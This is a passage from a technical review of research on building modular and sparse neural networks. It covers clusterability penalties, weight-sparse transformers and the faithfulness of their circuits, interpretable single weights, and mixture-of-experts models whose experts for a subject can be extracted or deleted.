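| Up–down module reversed | 99% | 1% | 14% |
| Left–right module reversed | 1% | 99% | 8% |

Disabling either module nearly eliminated movement along its own axis. This has the form of a double dissociation, although the percentages exaggerate it a little because the agent has to move at every step. If it stops moving up and down, the share of left and right moves must rise. When a module was reversed, the agent moved almost entirely along the affected axis but hardly ever reached the key. Each module therefore seems to control both whether the agent moves along its axis and which way it goes.

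It is less clear how well the remaining modules work on their own. In a three-dimensional version with moving obstacles, disabling any one of the three modules reduced the share of moves that ended in failure. The researchers take this to mean that the other modules can still make decisions. But the agent also made roughly five to ten times as many moves per episode and failed in 47 to 60 per cent of episodes, up from 23 per cent.

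A weaker penalty separated the modules only partially, even though the task divides neatly into vertical and horizontal moves. Disabling the up–down module reduced up and down moves from 50 to 5 per cent, but disabling the left–right module reduced left and right moves only from 50 to 28 per cent.

These agents probably specialised where the language models did not because the task's inputs and actions both divide into horizontal and vertical parts. Moving left or right depends mainly on horizontal positions, and moving up or down on vertical ones. The penalty also covered every layer from the inputs to the actions, so no unpenalised route could carry all the information to both modules. Both modules needed the input that identified the correct key, and they kept sharing it however strong the penalty was.

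A sparse network can be useful even without several modules. An agent trained on the video game Pong formed only one, but a drawing of its weights showed a strong connection from the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could use the opponent's position to locate the ball. This strategy would fail against an opponent who played differently. Other researchers had already found this flaw by another method. Agents trained without that input played almost as well.

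### The cost in accuracy

The effect on performance varies a lot between tasks. Brain-inspired training left accuracy at 100 per cent on both algebra tasks but lowered it from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues call such drops modest, but the drop on digits means a third more errors. On the formulas, the loss rose by about 28 per cent in one case and became roughly eight and eleven times as large in the other two, though it stayed small in absolute terms.

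When modules appeared, the grid agents' returns were 0.8 per cent lower on the key task and 11 to 13 per cent lower on the two tasks with moving obstacles. Training took 17 per cent longer, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swaps. But the final networks had about 90 to 96 per cent fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

The penalty's effect on language models' performance is still uncertain. Golechha and colleagues found no overall loss of performance on the models and tasks they studied, and left a full comparison of clusterability and performance to later work. In GPT-2 small, they raised C in one matrix at a time until C stopped rising or performance began to fall. The input matrices of the feed-forward layers could reach a higher C than the output matrices, except in the first layer, so some parts of the model are harder to separate than others. They monitored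 the loss on a subset of Wikipedia, but a model could keep its performance there while losing abilities that such text rarely requires.

An average can also hide which abilities the penalty removes. As the penalty on the grid agents increased, their networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. Under the strongest penalties, they used only the goal's position. The modules became fully independent, but partly because the agents were ignoring the obstacles.

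## Training with almost all weights set to zero

The penalties in the previous section act on connections between groups or between distant neurons. Another approach limits the total number of connections in the network, and training determines where they go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They hoped that if each neuron had only a few connections, the circuit for a given task would be small enough for a person to understand completely. They weren't trying to divide the network into modules.

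### Keeping only the largest weights

The training procedure adds two operations to each ordinary step:

1. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, the computer keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. The fraction shrinks slightly before the next step. It starts at 100 per cent, usually reaches its final value halfway through training, and stays there.

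A weight can become non-zero again after the procedure sets it to zero, because the optimiser still calculates an update for it. Suppose a matrix may keep only two weights, and these are 0.5 and −0.3. If those two don't change, a third weight can replace the −0.3 only if a single update moves it more than 0.3 away from zero. This makes it hard for new connections to form late in training, and Gao and colleagues think their method could be made to explore different patterns of connections more efficiently. Many neurons also stop responding to any input, though keeping at least four non-zero weights per neuron reduces the problem.

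The limit on nonzero weights gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a special status. In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the stream without changing the output, but rotating a matrix that is almost all zeros generally produces one with hardly any zeros, which would exceed the limit. The limit therefore favours storing a concept in one or a few coordinates, because each additional coordinate uses more of the allowed weights.

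The models also limit activations. In most parts of the network, only a quarter can be non-zero, which also helps to keep concepts separate. However, one table, which records how likely each token is to follow each other token, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. In each task, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For example, it might close a string with a single or a double quote, close a list with one bracket or two, or follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

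To find the circuit for a task, researchers train an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. When a node is off, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. This removes the node's information about the current input but still gives later layers a typical value.

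Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in a circuit, instead of all the others, the model became much worse at the task. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for their tasks, at least under mean ablation.

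Counting edges favours the sparse models, though. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges whether or not they all matter, while the same twenty nodes in a sparse model may have only a few. Counting nodes is fairer. Drori (2026) does this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. The main result therefore holds up, but its size depends on the task and the way of counting.

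### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is and copies the quote type to the current position. The copied value favours a double quote if it is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

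The bracket circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Its simplest version has 7 nodes and 4 edges and works in three steps. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average activation over those tokens. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is above it.

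Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. With one opening bracket in 20 tokens, the average is 1/20 = 0.05, and with two it is 0.10, so a threshold in between separates a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list has one long row and there are 40 tokens, the average is 2/40 = 0.05, the same as for the short flat list. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. They also correctly predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice.

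This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the complete model, not just the extracted circuit, made the error on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, so they may use a similar algorithm. However, Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They also removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit and scaled up others to compensate. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly understandable.

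### Whether the circuits match the model's own computation

A circuit can produce the right answers through a different computation from the full model's. Drori tested this by giving the search a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" if the sentence began with a male name and "when" if it began with a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. With so many nodes to choose from, the search can combine pieces of the model into a computation that the model doesn't normally perform.

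Drori also found that parts of a circuit can change roles when the rest of the model is turned off. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model. An attention head that attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the original model attended to all tokens equally in the circuit. It still produced the right answer there, but only because its remaining channels responded only to names.

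The clearest failure came in a test on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word must match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 89 per cent of these sentences and on 81 per cent of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the circuits they found were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

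Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Removing nodes makes the activations in the residual stream smaller, and the next normalisation scales them back up, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scale isn't a complete solution.

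Drori replaced missing activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used the mean, which might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is still a weak test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another input, and in their early experiments this test was much harder to pass. A reply to Drori's post recommends letting an adversary choose which unneeded nodes to ablate, as in adversarial parameter decomposition.

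As Drori points out, these criticisms concern the search for circuits, not the training of sparse models. They hardly affect the bracket circuit, since predictions based on it held in the full model. But they weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, because the model may not use some of the circuits being compared. Repeating the comparison with a stricter search would help.

### What single weights do

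Another way to study a sparse model avoids choosing a task at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can tell when a single weight matters. They took non-zero weights from the feed-forward layers and tested each one as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a large text the model's predictions change most.
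2. Give these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules in Python, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Discard any rule that applies to more than half of the text.
4. Measure how much of the damage disappears if the weight is restored only where the rule applies (the recovery), and how much disappears if it is restored only where the rule doesn't apply (the inverse).
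5. Score the rule by the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. The weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so the weight passes with a score of 0.8. Using both measures prevents a rule from passing if it covers only some of the places where the weight matters.

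A rule might also fit quirks of the text it was written for, so the strictest version of the test scores each rule on ten new text samples and requires a high average score that is unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
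| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models for writing the rules. The choice of language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, but it didn't change the order of the four models being compared.

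The method can also divide a neuron's role into parts. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. But most of the rules depend on only one token, and a rule specifies when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

These results qualify the earlier claim that weights are poor units for understanding a network. The claim holds for dense models, where almost no weights pass, but this is due to how people usually train networks, not to weights as such. It also holds for most non-zero weights in the sparse models, although some of the weights that fail may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model are easy to explain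 if one includes the zeros, but the share of explainable weights then depends mostly on how many weights the training procedure removed.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) weakens the case against neurons. It reports that circuits made of feed-forward neurons in ordinary language models can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders. Limiting activations also makes neurons easier to interpret, even with no limit on weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model, trained on children's stories, in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, another language model could tell whether that neuron was active on a new passage 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the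 same loss and 50 per cent by chance. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons (median 12) were enough to reproduce at least 95 per cent of the probability that the sparse model gave to its prediction.

None of this affects the objection about optimisation, which applies even to a weight with a clear role.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros that are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Training also calculates a dense gradient at every step, even though it then sets almost all of the weights to zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think that these sparse models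 will never be as efficient as dense ones. A comment from their side, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the extra computation as a terrible drawback that they accept because it guarantees clean circuits.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights does better on both, because those weights can go in more places. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, still lists this limit and the cost of training as open problems. Leading language models are far larger, so nobody can currently expect to build one this way.

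### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Dense models need much less compute, so it would be more useful to explain one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by placing a "bridge" before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. One half of each bridge converts a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model, and the other half converts them back.

The sparse model and the bridges are trained together. Training rewards accurate translation of activations between the two models. It also rewards correct final predictions when one model computes the first layers and the other computes the rest. The second reward matters because two models could have activations that are easy to translate and still use them differently.

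In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's channel for quote type from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, so they show only that the method can work. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow subject, such as deception, because explaining a large model's entire behaviour would take too much compute.

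*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W of a finished network by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which avoids training a second model. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. A unit with 10 inputs and 10 outputs has 20 connections but contributes to 100 entries of W, so a sum of such units can come close to a dense matrix.

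The units resemble the rank-one pieces of parameter decomposition, but each must also have few connections. The procedure alternates between improving B with A fixed and improving A with B fixed. It optimizes accuracy on activations that the model produces, because the limited number of connections can't reproduce W equally well in every direction.

Yan and colleagues matched the accuracy of transcoders and other methods using less than 1 per cent as much data. Their circuits also usually needed fewer connections to be sufficient or necessary for a task. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any model sparse training has produced. However, in the larger models they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the non-zero values because the errors added up. They also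 compared their method with a modified version of parameter decomposition, because the original wasn't accurate enough on a single matrix.

### Whether small circuits are modules

Even a small circuit isn't necessarily a module, because other tasks may use the same parts. The necessity test doesn't show whether they do, since it measures the damage to only one task.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues describe share parts with the rest of the model. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses only 9. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Some of these connections may have little effect. But Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes respond to things outside the task, and that in more complex circuits a concept often spans several nodes that also serve other purposes. They think this happens much less than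 in dense models.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, directly measured how many nodes the circuits for different classes of object share in image transformers. Removing 70 per cent of a trained model's weights doubled a measure of structural modularity, and removing 90 per cent nearly quadrupled it. But the circuit for recognising one class still took up about 15 to 16 per cent of the nodes, slightly more than before. In the original model, 2.7 per cent of the nodes belonged to at least 90 per cent of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. Pruning did not reduce this shared core.

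Zhang's circuits do contain the weights that each class depends on. In a pruned model that had not been trained further, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit undid up to 93 per cent of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits undid at most 42 per cent. A circuit can therefore matter much more to one class than to others and still overlap heavily with their circuits.

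This result may not apply to Gao and colleagues' models, which were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if the limit on nonzero weights applies while it learns, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already entangled. Training the same image model with sparse weights from the start would test this.

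Models that were sparse during training show some evidence of separable parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs need one rule, such as combining p and q into "p and q". Others need several, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu identified the parts of a circuit for combined proofs that were not in the circuits for single rules. Ablating these extra parts made a sparse model worse at combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

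This is half of a double dissociation. The other half probably wouldn't hold, because a model that can't use a rule alone is unlikely to be able to use it in a longer proof. The parts for single rules are therefore more like subroutines shared by several tasks than modules for whole tasks.

Sheng and Fu also found that the overlap between two circuits depends on how it is measured. When they compared a dense model with one that had 75 per cent of its weights set to zero, the circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to random. Counting shared nodes is therefore a weak way to decide whether circuits are modules. It would be better to ablate each of the 20 Python circuits in turn and measure performance on all 20 tasks each time,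 to see which circuits can be removed without damaging the others.

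## Sending different inputs to different modules

Another way to separate a network is to run only some of its parts on each input. The parts that don't run learn nothing from that input, so different parts can learn different things. Many large language models already work like this because it saves computation. Their parts are mostly poor modules, but two methods published in 2026 suggest that how good the modules are depends on the method for choosing which parts to run.

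### The mixture-of-experts layer

In a mixture of experts, each feed-forward layer consists of many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router. The router calculates one score per expert from the token's activations x. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is

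y = Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where pᵢ is the probability of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Suppose there are four experts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The output is 0.5·E₁(x) + 0.3·E₂(x), and the computer does not run the other two. A model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

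Without further pressure, training tends to end in the module collapse described earlier, because experts that start out slightly better receive more tokens and so more training. Developers prevent this collapse with a load-balancing loss:

L_LB = n·Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all n experts that the router can choose.

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i. With four experts and one expert per token, equal use gives a loss of 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

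### Why experts follow types of word

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture of experts and grouped tokens by the experts they activated. The groups corresponded to things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles rather than subjects like biology and law, and the tokens of a single document were scattered over many groups.

Two features of ordinary training make this likely. The router decides separately for each token, so nothing encourages it to send neighbouring tokens to the same expert. Developers also often calculate the load-balancing loss on only the few documents that one group of processors handles at a time. If these documents are all about biology, a biology expert would get too many tokens and a law expert none, and the loss would penalise this. But nearly every document contains prepositions and full stops, so dividing the work by type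 of word keeps the load fairly even in every batch. This may not be the whole explanation, as Wang and colleagues also cite work arguing that apparent specialisation largely reflects the geometry of the activations.

The neurons inside an expert may still be good units. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests how well probes can detect a concept from an expert's neurons. Probes using a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes using many, whereas single-neuron probes did much worse in dense models. Routing therefore seems to reduce superposition within experts, even if an expert as a whole has no clear subject.

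Experts that specialize in types of word make it hard to remove or extract the part of a network that handles one subject. A text about biology, for example, contains every type of word, so it uses most of the experts.

### One pool of experts per document

The tokens of a document usually concern the same subject. Wang and colleagues use this fact to train EMO, a mixture of experts in which all tokens of a document have to share a pool of experts. In each layer, training works as follows:

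1. The router calculates the probabilities for every token in the document.
2. The computer averages them over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool.
3. For each token, the computer sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. Each token goes to the k most probable experts in the pool.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, the pool has two of them, and each token uses one. The document consists of "cells", "divide" and a full stop.

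| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cells | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| divide | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | B | B |
| full stop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | C | B |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | | |

A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. The full stop would normally go to C, but within the pool its probabilities are 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for A and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for B, so B processes it. B therefore learns to handle full stops in texts about cells. In a document about contracts whose pool is C and D, C or D has to handle the full stops. Restricting each document to a pool makes each group of experts more self-sufficient, but several groups may learn the same thing unless a shared expert learns it for all of them.

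In early experiments, Wang and colleagues always used pools of 32 experts and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 36.6 per cent with 32 experts available but only 33.6 per cent with all 128, apparently because it had adapted to pools of one size. They therefore draw the size at random for each document, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. This raised the score with all experts to 38.1 per cent, but it also makes the constraint loose for many documents. The average pool has 67.5 experts, and only about a fifth of documents have a pool of 32 or fewer.

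Load balancing normally works against the pools, because it pushes each document's tokens to spread across the experts. Wang and colleagues instead count each expert's use across all the groups of processors, so biology texts can use one set of experts as long as other texts use the rest. Training was unstable with the usual way of counting.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and eight are active per token. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, and they trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data.

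The researchers extract the experts for a subject by running the model on some example questions, ranking the experts in each layer by their average probability, and deleting all but the highest-ranked. Five examples are usually enough. EMO's scores on the exam subjects fall by about 1 percentage point when it keeps 25 per cent of its experts, and by about 3 points when it keeps 12.5 per cent. With the same cuts, the standard model's scores fall by about 10 and 15 points respectively.

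These drops are larger than they look, because the models score not far above chance. EMO scores 42.8 per cent on MMLU with all its experts, and guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent. With 12.5 per cent of its experts, EMO scores 39.9 per cent, so it loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. A standard model that falls 15 points from 42.4 per cent loses nearly all of its advantage. With eight experts per layer, the standard model answered a question about how long two friends had slept by repeating "2005". EMO with eight experts solved it, though it got other such questions wrong.

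In a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens, EMO cut down to 32 experts did at least as well as a standard 32-expert model that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch.

They say that the complete EMO model matches the standard one. Their own scores suggest a small cost:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
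| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower on four of the five, and the average difference is about 1 point. It also scored lower on the same four in the shorter run, so chance is less likely to explain the difference. Losing 1 point would be worthwhile to get separable experts, but that is as large as the reported loss from deleting three quarters of them.

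The averages also leave out MMLU's "other" category, which collects questions that fit no subject. In the shorter run, small subsets of EMO did worse on these questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that abilities are localised, since a mixed category should need experts from many groups. This is plausible, but it also means a small subset is only useful if someone knows its intended use in advance.

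The experts in EMO specialize by subject. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they activated, they found clusters for health, US politics, and film and music reviews. They also measured how similarly 24 kinds of web page activated the experts, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearer in later layers than in early ones.

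Some of this structure can be added after a model has been trained. Wang and colleagues trained the finished standard model with document pools for another 50 billion tokens, 5 per cent of the original training. With only a quarter of its experts, this model's MMLU score fell from 42.3 to 38.8, a much smaller drop than the original standard model's but larger than EMO's.

EMO's subsets do well on the "on" test, at least if attention and the other shared parts stay in place. The "off" test would involve deleting the biology experts and checking that the model fails at biology but can still answer questions about law. Wang and colleagues suggest using EMO this way as future work, for example to disable biomedical knowledge that someone could misuse. They did try replacing a module, by training a 32-expert subset further and putting it back into the complete model. This improved the model, but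 not to the level of the subset alone.

### Making groups of neurons compete

A network can select a module for each input without a router. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, by Rossigneux and Haroun, describes a method called Sparse Competitive Modules, which divides a layer of an ordinary network into groups of neurons. For each input, the method calculates every group's energy, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. It keeps the group with the highest energy and sets the other groups' activations to zero, so the classification loss trains only the selected group in that layer.

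An additional loss keeps this competition useful. A softmax turns the energies into a probability q for each group, and the loss is

L_route = average of H(q) − H(average of q).

H is the entropy, which is zero if one group has all the probability and highest if all groups are equally likely. Minimising the first term makes the choice sharper for each input. The second term keeps all groups in use over a batch of inputs.

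The loss is low only when the choices are sharp and vary between inputs. Suppose there are two groups and two inputs. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for one input and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, the average entropy is 0.33. The average of the probabilities is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, so the loss is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.36. If both inputs have probabilities (0.9, 0.1), or both have (0.5, 0.5), the two terms are equal and the loss is 0.

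This loss does not use the class labels. A further refinement also learns how many neurons each group should have, within a fixed total.

Rossigneux and Haroun mainly tested small image classifiers with 100 classes. They measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning group. The mutual information is zero if the class gives no information about which group wins, and at most 1.39 with four groups. The next table shows the results with one layer divided into four groups.

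| Training method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Similar classes, such as different dogs, shared a group about three times as often as chance would predict. The comparison with the other two methods is a little unfair, because neither trains the most active group to mean anything. A learned router is a more informative comparison. With four groups, the router gave similar accuracy to competition by energy and somewhat less specialisation. With 16 groups, its accuracy was 51.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for competition by energy.

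The most useful result on modules comes from a control experiment in which Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same additional loss but left all the groups active. The most active group still depended on the class, so the network had usage-based modularity. But when they kept only the most active group at test time, accuracy fell sharply. Each group had learned to rely on the others because it never had to work alone during training. Networks trained with a single active group also do worse when all groups are on. With two layers divided into groups, accuracy fell from 59.4 to 36.2 per cent.

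They also ablated each group in turn and compared the damage to the classes that mostly use it with the damage to all other classes.

| Training method and layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Clusterability penalty, second layer | 37.4 points | 15.5 points |
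| Clusterability penalty, third layer | 24.5 points | 10.6 points |
| Competitive, second layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Competitive, third layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points |

These results are much weaker than the mutual information results. In the second layer, the gap between the two drops is 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 points with ordinary training. The clusterability penalty gives a larger gap there, but one of its four groups is responsible for 69 of the 100 classes, while competition divides the classes almost evenly. The benefit of competition is clearer in the third layer, but removing a group there still lowers accuracy on the other classes by 9 points, so the groups are far from independent. These figures come from a single training run per method.

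Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already used the same two entropy terms to train ModuleFormer, a language model whose attention layers also consist of experts. They then trained it further on Python code, with a loss that concentrated the work on fewer experts, and deleted the experts it used least. They could remove 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters without reducing its score on a programming test. On this test, they compared the pruned model with versions that had whole layers removed, but not with a pruned standard mixture of experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts and got much worse with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts. This may be because the entropy terms apply to single tokens, so nothing encourages the tokens of a document to use the same experts.

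### Deleting the experts for one subject

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, ran the "off" test on a language model with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so they build each one from two halves. In one version, each of 512 first halves combines with each of 512 second halves to make the 262,144 experts. With so many experts, each is very narrow. One responds to US states, and two others distinguish "Bay" in the name of a place from "Bay" in "Bayesian". Researchers can switch off a single expert, but changing the weights in either of its halves would also change 511 others, because each half belongs to 512 experts.

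Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router gave that expert at least twice as much probability on that subject as on any other. Deleting the biology experts reduced accuracy by 4.7 points on biology questions, 1.9 points on health questions, and no more than 0.8 points on any other subject. The model scored only about 35 per cent on the whole test, so a drop of 4.7 points is considerable. The effect was much stronger for programming languages. Without its Python experts, a version of Monet trained on code lost 30.6 points on Python problems and an average of 1.1 points on problems in five other languages.

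The separation worked better for some subjects than others. Deleting the law experts reduced accuracy on law by only 0.8 points. Deleting the physics experts reduced accuracy by 1.2 points in physics but 1.7 in chemistry, although differences this small may be noise. Overall, even the better of Monet's two versions averaged about half a point to two points below dense models of similar size.

Park and colleagues applied the same criterion to OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts, and found no subject experts. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in their own standard model. But OLMoE has only 64 experts per layer, so each has to cover far more than a Monet expert does.

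In EMO and Monet, training determines which experts a subject uses, whereas *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets people decide. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and adds one new expert per layer, which it trains on its own data beside the public expert. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen, so experts trained in different places all learn to work with the same public expert. Each expert has its own row of the router's weights. Combining the experts only requires putting these rows together, and removing an expert means deleting its row.

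The full FlexOlmo model has one public expert per layer and seven others, for subjects such as mathematics, code and news. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, and its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. FlexOlmo gives a stronger guarantee than the other methods that the influence of the private news data is gone, because that data never affected any other expert. However, a fact from the news data would remain in the model if it also appeared in the public data.

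FlexOlmo fixes its experts in advance. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 over a range of tests, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Wang and colleagues object that this approach requires someone to label the data by subject, and that fixed subjects make it hard to apply the model to new ones.

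### Modules for subjects and modules for computations

To answer a biology question, a model has to interpret the question, recall facts, and sometimes do arithmetic. Questions about physics or law require most of the same steps. If a set of experts is sufficient for biology when combined with the model's shared parts, then together they must cover all of these steps, so the set is a module for a subject rather than for a single computation.

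The step that handles arithmetic could be in the attention layers or the shared expert, which every extracted subset keeps. The biology and physics subsets could also include the same arithmetic experts. Or each subject could have its own copy of the step, as in the earlier example of dividing an image classifier by class, where the cat and dog modules each need an edge detector. EMO's training might encourage copies, for the same reason that B had to learn to handle full stops in the worked example.

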